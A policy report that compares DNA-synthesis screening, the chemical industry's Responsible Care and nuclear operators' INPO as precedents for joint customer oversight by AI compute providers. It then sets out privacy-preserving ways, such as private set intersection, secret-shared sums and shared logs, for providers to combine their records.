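The AI companies' agreements are too recent to show whether competitors keep such promises. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, make chemicals or run nuclear power stations have tried to police themselves for much longer. In each industry, a careless company could cause trouble for all the others, so careful ones had reason to worry about what their rivals were doing.

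### How DNA sellers check their orders

Biologists order DNA by uploading its sequence as a string of letters, and the seller makes the molecule and mails it to them. Someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus this way. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from an American biology research consortium. In 2009 five of the largest sellers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

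Its members follow a common protocol. As Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reported when the consortium was founded, they compare the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens. They also check who the customer is. If a sequence looks dangerous, staff ask about the customer's institution and plans before deciding whether to make it. Members promise to keep records and to refuse and report suspicious orders. They know more about each order than a compute provider knows about a workload, because they can't make DNA without reading its sequence.

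A company has to show that it can screen before it joins the IGSC, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require any retesting. A member could therefore let its software fall behind and stay in the consortium for years. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, says the entry test's two sets of sequences, a small one of controlled sequences and one of about 1,000 mostly harmless sequences, are both significantly out of date.

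The IGSC estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making DNA. This figure is rough at best, since the five founders gave the same one in 2009 and the consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. EBRC says nobody knows how much of the DNA sold has been screened. Coverage looks much worse when measured by number of companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known sellers have screening that outsiders can identify. A federation of the five hyperscalers would similarly leave smaller compute providers uncovered.

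### Does the missing fifth matter?

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that screening with 80% coverage can be useful even if an attacker needs only one careless seller. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the essay, funds DNA security projects and has an interest in the idea that screening can succeed.

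How well screening works depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of sellers screen, and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a seller at random has a 72% chance of being refused and a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If nothing happens after a refusal, the attacker can try again, and the chance of success within three attempts is 63%. With enough attempts, success is almost certain. But if each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the attempts, because the police investigate or the attacker gives up, the chance of ever succeeding is 44%. If each refusal has a 90% chance of ending them, the chance of ever succeeding is 30%.

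Partial coverage is therefore much more useful if someone acts on a refusal. For compute providers, this strengthens the case for sharing warnings and reporting the most serious cases to the authorities. IFP's own, more detailed model also suggests that a small federation would achieve little. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% made hardly any difference, while the benefits grew quickly above 50 or 60%.

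The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which sellers screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing a list of those that do, since attackers could use it to find the ones that don't. This conflicts with letting members advertise that they belong, which is one of the main rewards for joining a voluntary scheme. Compute providers would face the same conflict, though it would be less severe for the biggest jobs because most small clouds can't host them.

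DNA customers can also split their orders by buying short fragments from several companies and joining them in a laboratory, and each fragment may look harmless. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that because of new assembly techniques, screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make whole genes, so IFP regards split orders as a problem of coordination as much as technology. Work on an industry-wide clearinghouse to detect them has just begun, about 17 years after the consortium was founded. Compute providers probably shouldn't expect a federation set up to check individual customers to start combining its records later on its own.

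### Why DNA companies are asking for a law

The cost of screening DNA orders does not fall with the price of DNA, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, warns that this strains the voluntary system. Comparing sequences is now cheap and can be done with free software, so most of the cost comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the check would take 7 to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order. With help from AI, the check cost $1.18, or at most 2% of that order.

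Compute providers have a large advantage here. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting 20,000 of them for 90 days costs about $86 million, and a thorough investigation costing $50,000 would add less than 0.1%. Providers would face the DNA industry's difficulty only if a federation required them to investigate customers with a few dozen chips, which it could avoid by setting a minimum size for the stricter checks.

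Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA manufacturer, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, and that sellers who skip it may win those orders. Gammack calls the consortium's arrangement "largely an honor system". ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that researchers posing as customers got several American companies to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. IFP adds that some sellers who say they screen do it badly.

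Leading DNA companies have therefore asked governments to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter of June 2026 signed by American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI executives were asking for a law on another industry, so their support is weak evidence of how they would react to compulsory checks on compute. The manufacturers would have to obey the law, but those that already screen would gain from it because it would raise their competitors' costs.

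For this reason, some people worry that big companies will shape the rules to keep out small ones. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this among the main policy challenges. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, find the worry largely unpersuasive because the DNA market is fragmented and cheap screening tools are available. The first reason is weaker for compute, where five companies own most of the chips, so small cloud providers would have more reason to worry than small DNA companies do.

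Companies also resist strict rules when they don't know what the rules will cover. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises a proposal by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, who point out that a cautious seller may lose legitimate customers while a relaxed one may be fined. Experts agree on how to classify about 76% of the sequences in the consortium's test sets and actively disagree on 5%. The rest are too poorly studied to judge. Beal and Alexanian suggest enforcing the rules only for the sequences that experts agree on. A separate industry group released its first standards of this kind by September 2025, and voluntary testing by outsiders began a month later.

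Compute providers could start the same way, with cases they would probably agree on quickly, such as a customer who gives a false company name and rents enough chips to cross a compute threshold. They could leave a classifier's borderline flags for later. But the same 38,000 chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a model for cyberattacks, whereas a DNA sequence stays dangerous or harmless no matter who orders it, so the share of clear cases may be much smaller than 76%.

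### What the law requires in late 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American DNA screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition on federal research funding under President Biden, which President Trump's administration withdrew in mid-2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for life sciences will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that a government institute has tested, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a buyer who breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

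Privately funded laboratories and companies can buy from anyone, and a seller with only private customers doesn't have to screen. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, could change this by directing the Commerce Department to write rules for the industry. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists audits, support for detecting split orders and penalties of up to $750,000 for companies among the bill's provisions. In mid-November, this bill and a similar one in the House were still pending, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. The EU has put screening into its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has named compulsory screening a priority.

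The funding condition is the more interesting part for compute providers because it works without an industry-wide law. IFP spoke with a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. The government had created a club benefit, access to federally funded buyers, large enough to change a foreign company's behaviour. Governments could likewise rent chips only from providers that take part in joint oversight. This would matter to small clouds that hope for public contracts, but less to a provider whose income comes mainly from one large private AI developer.

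### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

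In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should do but set no targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study, published in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

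King and Lenox studied whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They had unusually good data because a federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including about three years before the programme began. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

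A pound of arsenic does far more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. On their scale, the arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year:

**relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and branch**

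A company counted as improving if the average of its plants' relative emissions, weighted by plant size, fell from one year to the next. Using relative emissions kept a large paint factory from looking worse than a small one just because it made more paint.

The members had higher relative emissions than other companies when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by almost half over the period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members continued at about their previous rate.

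This is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it down. The apparent slowdown was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but few companies joined or left, so that test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The models explained only a small part of the variation, because a factory's emissions can stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment.

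King and Lenox suspect that some dirty companies joined to look responsible and then relaxed their efforts, since membership made it harder for outsiders to tell them from clean ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this as a general difficulty for self-regulation, along with free-riding. Compute providers should therefore be wary if the companies with the loosest customer checks are among the first to apply. An entry test would help, but the DNA consortium shows that passing one is weak evidence of a company's practices ten years later.

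King and Lenox also note that fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish disappear, whereas chemical companies were mainly protecting their reputation, which they could do by reducing pollution or by improving public relations. Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* similarly describes how the association used voluntary improvements to discourage new regulation. A compute federation whose members mostly fear new laws would also be tempted to settle for good public relations, such as a well-written annual report.

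### What changed after the study

The industry had already begun to reconsider. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. The association later also required outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's work with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

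It is much less clear how much certification reduced pollution. An auditor who certifies a management system checks that a company has procedures and follows them, but a company can do both without setting an ambitious target. Certification also arrived alongside new technology and stricter laws, which affected members and non-members alike. For compute providers, an auditor who confirms that a know-your-customer procedure exists would be less useful than one who tests it by submitting a suspicious application.

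In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two papers comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. In one, they found that membership led to more toxic air pollution, and in the other, that it made industrial accidents less likely. Both findings would make sense if companies worked hardest to prevent harm to themselves, since an explosion damages a company's own plant while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours. A compute federation might similarly be good at preventing stolen accounts and unpaid bills but do little about an otherwise well-behaved customer whose model endangers the public.

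### Nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other American reactors feared that another accident anywhere could end their business, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

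INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other power companies, who watch the operators at work, read maintenance records and interview managers. These staff can recognise bad practice that an ordinary auditor would miss, and they take good ideas back to their own companies. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The public doesn't see the ratings, but the heads of the other companies do. INPO has traditionally presented them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant sits among colleagues who know the result and would share the consequences of an accident. Secrecy also makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems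 rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect a fine. The nuclear industry largely separates the two, with INPO concentrating on learning and a government regulator on enforcement.

A poor rating can also cost an operator money. The operators own a mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the expense of long shutdowns. It requires policyholders to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. American law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety, because the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute to the compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance.

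The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that can close a reactor, stands behind INPO's oversight. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has rarely had to turn to the commission, but every chief executive knows it can.

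### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Output is only a rough guide to safety. A reactor that rarely breaks down is probably well maintained, but a company can also raise output by postponing a repair.

The timing makes it hard to give INPO most of the credit. Output rose by 10 percentage points in INPO's first decade and by 22 in the second, when many states began to expose power companies to competition and a few specialised operators started buying up reactors. Both changes gave managers strong reasons to shorten shutdowns. The regulator had also tightened its rules after 1979, and the operators had gained years of experience. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't separate these effects by comparing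 members with non-members, as King and Lenox did.

There has been no other meltdown at an American commercial reactor, but such accidents are so rare that there might not have been one even without INPO. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years, and inspectors from both INPO and the government had missed it. Still, INPO's peer inspections and penalties address the weaknesses that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care, and they probably did some good.

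However, INPO is poor evidence for a federation without central management. It has several hundred staff and a large budget from members' fees. It can't order a company to shut a reactor, but a company that defied it would risk losing its insurance and would attract the regulator's attention. INPO's recommendations are therefore much closer to orders than anything a secretariat could issue.

### How compute providers compare

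| | DNA sellers | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 IGSC members in 2022, over 700 known sellers | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | All US operators are members | Five own 71% of AI compute, and 209 clouds rent out chips |
| Harm to the others when one fails | Small so far | Bad reputation | Closures, stricter rules and shared compensation | Uncertain |
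| How outsiders can check | Test orders | Emissions reports required by law | Long visits by experts | Invoices and test applications |
| Main penalty | Loss of federally funded buyers from 2027 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the regulator | None yet |
| What non-members gain | Orders that members refuse or delay | A better reputation for the industry at no cost | There are no non-members | Customers who dislike checks |

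Like the nuclear operators, the hyperscalers are few enough that their chief executives could easily meet once a year to compare results. But most power companies of the 1980s had a regional monopoly and hardly competed, so they could let each other's engineers into the control room. Google would presumably not want Microsoft's staff to spend two weeks reading its customer files. Inspectors could instead come from public supercomputing centres, which know the hardware and rarely compete for commercial customers. The small cloud providers are more like the chemical companies, too numerous for much personal pressure and often too little known to worry about their reputation.

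Companies seem to police each other most seriously when they expect to suffer for each other's failures. Compute providers may not expect this. If someone trained a dangerous model on rented chips, the public would probably blame the developer first and might never learn the cloud provider's name. DNA sellers are in a similar position because, as IFP notes, misused DNA is difficult to trace to its manufacturer. Better records would make misuse easier to trace in both industries, but they would also make each provider easier to sue, so a provider's lawyers might prefer not to keep them.

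King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law had forced both members and non-members to report their emissions for years beforehand. Nobody could run a similar test for compute today. Providers that want to know whether joint oversight works should record how many risky applicants they accept before the federation starts, ideally by sending identical test applications to future members and non-members. Without this baseline, they might see an encouraging trend but have no way to tell what caused it, as happened to INPO's supporters.

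An insurance link would be harder to copy. It works for reactors because the insurer faces enormous claims if a plant fails. A cloud company's insurer mostly covers fires, outages and data theft, and would pay little or nothing if a customer's model harmed strangers. The insurer might still offer a discount for good security, but that would encourage providers to protect models from theft, not to question a paying customer. A mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's would also be a common fund, which the federation is meant to do without.

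The three industries differ most in what companies gain by staying out. A nuclear operator could hardly manage without INPO. A chemical company outside Responsible Care avoided the paperwork and still shared in any improvement in the industry's image. King and Lenox suggest that it may also have attracted more attention from critics, which would explain why non-members cleaned up faster. A DNA seller that doesn't screen can win orders directly from those that do. Compute providers are closest to the DNA sellers in this respect. The DNA companies most committed to voluntary screening kept it up for 17 years, and many now want the government to require it of their competitors.

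## How could providers combine their records without a central database?

Like the DNA sellers, compute providers have to combine their records to detect a customer who splits work among them. A shared database of every customer's use would allow this, but it would also expose each member's best customers and give whoever ran it a larger role than a secretariat's. Cryptographic methods can compare or add up private records while each owner keeps its own. These methods only work if all members record the same things in the same form.

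### What members need to record in the same way

Someone who reads "Harbour AI Ltd" in one file and "Harbour A.I. Limited" in another will probably guess that they are the same company. Software that compares scrambled records can't make that guess, because changing even one letter of a name produces an unrelated result. Careless data entry therefore causes more missed matches in a private system than in an open one.

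| Item | What members have to agree on | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identifier | One code for each company | One customer looks like two |
| Ownership links | How much ownership counts as control | Subsidiaries look unrelated |
| Chip-hours | Chip models, and who reports resold chips | Members count the same chips twice |
| Dates | The period each record covers | Totals for different periods don't add up |
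| Reason for concern | A short list of reasons with definitions | An unpaid bill looks like a security threat |

Members could identify customers by their legal entity identifier (LEI), a public 20-character code for companies and other organisations. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study of money laundering by the Bank for International Settlements, describes the LEI as the only global standard of its kind. The LEI register also lists which companies own which. A separate Beneficial Ownership Data Standard covers the people who ultimately own a company, including their shares and voting rights. A federation could require an LEI from any customer that rents more than a few hundred chips, and treat all companies with the same controlling owner as one customer.

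Members should exchange chip-hours and chip models rather than estimates of operations. Renting 20,000 H100s for 90 days comes to 43.2 million chip-hours at any assumed utilisation, so the federation can change its assumption later without collecting the data again. The federation also needs a rule for resold capacity. If a neocloud rents 10,000 chips to Microsoft, Microsoft rents them to a developer, and both the neocloud and Microsoft report the developer's use, the developer's total will be 10,000 chips too high. Members could avoid this by counting only the record from the company that deals with the final user.

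Quarterly reports can miss a training run that exceeds a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a 90-day run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and starts halfway through a quarter. It adds 6 × 10^25 to each of two quarterly reports, so both stay below the threshold. With daily records, members could add up the operations in any 90-day period, including the one that contains the whole run.

To share their reasons for suspecting a customer, compute providers could borrow from COSMIC, a platform that Singapore's central bank built so that commercial banks could warn each other about customers. *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022), a set of case studies from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes COSMIC's fixed template. A bank fills in the customer's registration number, the warning signs, the dates of the account and the reason for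 any alert. The bank may start sharing only when the customer shows a serious enough combination of warning signs.

### Warnings between pairs of providers

The simplest design needs no cryptography beyond what secure email uses. COSMIC, a platform banks use to share information about suspicious customers, has three kinds of message that would suit this design. A bank with mild suspicions can send a *request* for information to other banks involved in the customer's activity. If the signs are stronger, it sends them what it has without being asked, which COSMIC calls *provide*. A bank that has reported the customer to the authorities and decided to close the account adds an *alert* to a watchlist. National Law Review reports that the platform has launched with six banks. Singapore's central bank owns it, but compute providers could send the same kinds of message directly to each other.

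Such voluntary exchanges can become routine. A US law protects banks from being sued for sharing suspicions with each other, and FATF reports that between 2017 and 2019 an average of 15,900 suspicious activity reports a year mentioned these exchanges. This suggests that banks use the channel, but it doesn't show how many criminals they caught.

Compute providers would have more trouble than banks knowing whom to ask. A payment has a sender and a recipient, so a bank can see which other bank was involved. A compute provider would have to ask every member, which would tell all its competitors who its customer is and that it has doubts about that customer.

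Dutch banks and insurers have limited this kind of exposure since 1997 with a fraud register that at first gives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the security department that asked has to contact the one that made the entry, and both check that they have the right person. Members cannot reject someone solely because of a match. The register also notifies a member if someone the member searched for is added within the next two months. A compute federation would want all of these rules, especially the notifications, because a customer splitting work may apply to several providers in the same week.

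### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Members could instead write their entries in a shared log and each keep a copy. Websites already depend on a similar system called Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from one of many approved companies. In 2011 an attacker broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued false certificates for Google's sites. Google's engineers then designed public logs of certificates. Chrome and Safari now reject a new certificate unless it comes with evidence that it is in the logs, so website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

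The logs rely on hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the original data. The software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any entry would change that final value, so members who compare it will notice if somebody has changed an old entry or shown them different versions of the log. Checking that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

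A log that everyone can read would suit the federation's membership list, its current formulas and the dates on which each provider filed its reports, but not customer names. For customer data, a provider could publish only a hash of its monthly table and keep the table itself. The provider would need to add a long random number to the table before hashing it, or a rival could guess likely figures and hash them until one matched. If an incident happened a year later, an auditor could ask for the table and use the hash to confirm that the provider hadn't changed it. The provider could delete the table and the random number when it no longer needed them, which would make the hash left in the log useless.

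But the log can't show that a table was accurate when the provider made it. Certificate Transparency also benefits from browser enforcement, because a website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors. Compute has no equivalent, since a customer can still use its chips if the provider leaves the customer out of the log.

### Finding the customers that two providers share

Private set intersection lets two providers find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. Exchanging hashes of the LEIs wouldn't keep the lists private, because the codes are public and a rival could hash the entire register and look up every match.

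In one common method, each provider also uses a secret number. Suppose the agreed formula turns a customer's LEI into 3. Provider A raises 3 to the power of its secret number, 5, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Since 3^5 is 243, the remainder is 13. A sends 13 to provider B, which does the same with its own secret number, 7, and gets 9. If B has the same customer, it also starts from 3 and gets 2. It sends 2 to A, which applies its secret number and also gets 9.

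Both routes end at 9 because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. A customer whose code becomes 4 would end at 16, which wouldn't match. With a number as small as 23, anyone could work out the secrets by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The two providers learn which customers they share and how long each other's list is, but learn nothing about how many chips anyone rents. Ten providers would need 45 comparisons, which software could easily run every night. Including only customers above a minimum size would be sensible and would also protect small companies' privacy.

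A provider could abuse the method by entering the names of companies it wants as customers, to find out whether a rival serves them. One possible safeguard is the digital version of the LEI that BIS describes, which lets a company prove its identity automatically. If customers had to sign their rental applications with it, a provider could be required to show a signature for every name it entered. That would need a more complicated protocol and the cooperation of customers, who have little to gain from it.

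### Adding up a customer's use in secret

Providers that know they share a customer still have to work out its total compute use. They could do this with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Addition is the easiest calculation to do this way.

Suppose one unit is 10^25 operations, and a customer has used 4 units at provider A, 5 at B and 3 at C. The threshold is 10 units, or 10^26 operations. The providers work modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits of any sum. To split its figure of 4, A picks 61 and 17 at random and then chooses 26, because 61 + 17 + 26 = 104, which is 4 modulo 100. It keeps 61 and sends 17 to B and 26 to C. B and C split their own figures in the same way.

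| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 61 | 17 | 26 | 4 |
| B splits 5 | 30 | 48 | 27 | 5 |
| C splits 3 | 12 | 75 | 16 | 3 |
| **Each provider's sum modulo 100** | **3** | **40** | **69** | **12** |

Each provider adds the shares in its column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, so the customer is above the threshold. B has seen only the number 17 from A, and would have been just as likely to see 17 if A's figure had been 0 or 90.

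The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 100, a customer with 103 units would appear to have 3, and OpenAI's whole fleet, which could perform about 450 units in 90 days, would appear to have performed 50. The units also need to be smaller. The earlier customer with 20,000 H100s at each of two providers used 5.2 units at each, or 10.4 in total, which exceeds the threshold of 10. If both providers round down to 5, the total is 10 and doesn't exceed it. Providers can fix both problems by using smaller units and a much larger modulus, which adds almost no computation.

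Two members can learn more by working together. Before anyone announces a result, A and B have two of C's shares, 12 and 75, but they can learn nothing about C's figure without the third, 16. Afterwards, they can subtract their own figures, 4 and 5, from the total of 12 and find that C's is 3. No encryption can prevent this, because they need only the total and their own figures. A alone can work out that B and C have 8 units between them.

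Larger groups offer more protection against collusion. With ten members, two who collude learn only the combined total of the other eight. Members that don't serve the customer can take part by entering zero, which also hides who does serve it. The protection is weaker if the colluders already know that most of the others entered zero.

Providers might prefer to reveal only whether the total is above the threshold, since a rival could infer from the exact figure how large a developer's next model will be. They would then have to keep the numbers 3, 40 and 69 private and use them in a further joint calculation whose only output is yes or no. Comparing each number with the threshold of 10 would not help, because each is random and by itself reveals nothing about the total. The providers must instead work through the hidden total digit by digit, which involves multiplying hidden numbers and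 exchanging more messages. This is slower and easier to get wrong than addition, but speed hardly matters for a monthly check of the largest customers.

A yes-or-no answer can still reveal the total if members can repeat the calculation with different figures. If A enters 2, the total is 10 and the answer is no. If A then enters 3, the total is 11 and the answer is yes, so A knows that the others have 8. The federation should therefore run the calculation once per period and make every member log a hash of its figure beforehand.

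Simple addition also fails if a single member goes offline, because the remaining shares add up to a random number. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method that lets, for example, any seven of ten members recover the result. But seven colluding members could also recover everyone's private figures. A federation would have to decide whether it is more worried about members going offline or members colluding.

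### What banks gained by combining their data

Banking has the same splitting problem and offers some evidence on how much sharing helps. In Project Aurora, BIS tested how much more money laundering banks could detect together. Its researchers generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and companies, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They hid two kinds of laundering in the data. In one, money branched out through layers of accounts and came together again. In the other, launderers kept their payments small enough to avoid reporting rules.

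The researchers compared banks that worked alone with four kinds of collaboration. In three of them, banks sent data to a central system after encrypting the identities and adding random noise to the payment details. In the fourth, each bank kept its customers' payment data in-house, trained a detection model on it, and shared only the changes to the model.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms than with fixed rules |
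|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| Each bank alone, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| One pool per country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| One pool per country, plus a shared model | 70% | Over 75% |
| One pool for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| No pool, only a shared model | Probably 60 to 70% | 40% |

BIS's headline result is that banks working together found up to three times as many launderers as banks working alone with fixed rules. A bank that switched to machine learning would find more than twice as many without sharing anything, so pooling the data increased that number by at most half.

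The design without pooled data is the closest to what compute providers would want, but its results are mixed. BIS puts the design's detection rate slightly below 70% in one passage, but in another says it found twice as many launderers as fixed rules, which would be closer to 50%. The design reduced false alarms by 40%, no better than banks achieved alone with machine learning. It also missed many of the links between launderers at different banks, and it still needed a trusted central server to combine the changes to the model.

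Aurora didn't test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation, although BIS considers both worth investigating. Aurora's researchers first tried to encrypt all the data in a way that allows calculations on the encrypted values, but gave up because the encrypted files were too large. Compute providers would be much less likely to have this problem because they would be adding one number per large customer, whereas Aurora searched for unknown patterns in a network of payments.

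The data was also unrealistically tidy. Every bank used the same format and no field was missing, whereas the physicists are still correcting their grid's accounts after twenty years. BIS announced a second phase on its *Project Aurora* page in July 2025, to look for uses with real data.

Other tests have also found improvements, though of varying size. In later work, BIS found that analysis by a payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, with a 26% improvement for patterns they hadn't seen before. Swift (2025), the international payments network, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one, the institutions checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In another, a jointly trained model was twice as effective, according to FF News, though it too was trained on artificial transactions.

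In a British pilot with real data, three banks combined a year of payments by small and medium-sized companies, with account numbers scrambled, and software found large clusters of unusual activity. FATF reports that a number of these clusters had ordinary explanations when the banks investigated them. A compute federation should expect false alarms too, so someone with access to the customer would have to look into each high total.

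### Why the Dutch banks closed their joint utility

The most ambitious attempt with real customers was Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), a company that ABN Amro, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank founded in July 2020. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* describes a pilot in which the five banks analysed a year of transactions in a single batch. They hoped to move towards real-time monitoring.

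TMNL had a central database, but it didn't contain names. Each bank replaced names, account numbers and company registration numbers with scrambled values before sending its data. All five used the same secret keys, which a third party kept, so an account had the same scrambled value at every bank. TMNL could therefore follow money from one bank to another without knowing whose it was. When it found an unusual pattern, it sent each bank a code that only that bank could match to a customer. The bank then investigated and decided whether to tell the authorities.

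According to FATF, by 2022 this had turned up many cases that no single bank could have found, and the banks had reported some of them to the Dutch financial intelligence unit. FATF gives no count, so it is hard to say how much TMNL contributed.

The banks also wanted TMNL to take over monitoring from them, which Dutch law did not allow. The government prepared an amendment, but critics, including the Dutch data protection authority, called the project mass surveillance. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* argued that even the existing arrangement had no legal basis. The EU then agreed on new anti-money-laundering rules. Nextens reported that the finance minister told parliament TMNL did not comply with them, because they would let banks investigate only high-risk customers in this way.

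In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the new regulation, O’Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. The financial intelligence unit thought this premature, according to *Dutch FIU laments ‘premature’ wind down of TMNL* (O’Donoghue, 2024). The Dutch government still plans a pilot so that data sharing can start properly in mid-2027, when the new rules take effect, according to its overview of those rules, *Overzicht lastenluwe implementatiekeuzes AML-pakket*.

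TMNL's technology seems to have worked, but scrambling the names did not overcome the main objection. The system collected the payment records of every business customer, nearly all of them innocent, before anyone had a reason to suspect them. A compute federation would face less of this criticism if it compared only very large customers and never pooled their records. Providers would still be wise to settle the legal questions before building the software, since the Dutch banks spent four years on a system they then had to close.

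### When a member enters a false figure

Secure computation gives the correct result for whatever numbers the members enter, even false ones. If A enters 0 instead of 4 in the earlier example, the total is 8 and the customer appears to be below the threshold. A can then add its 4 back to learn the true total, which the honest members don't know. C could also wait until the end and announce 60 instead of 69, which would change the total to 3. Stronger protocols can detect C's change, but none can detect that A's original figure was false.

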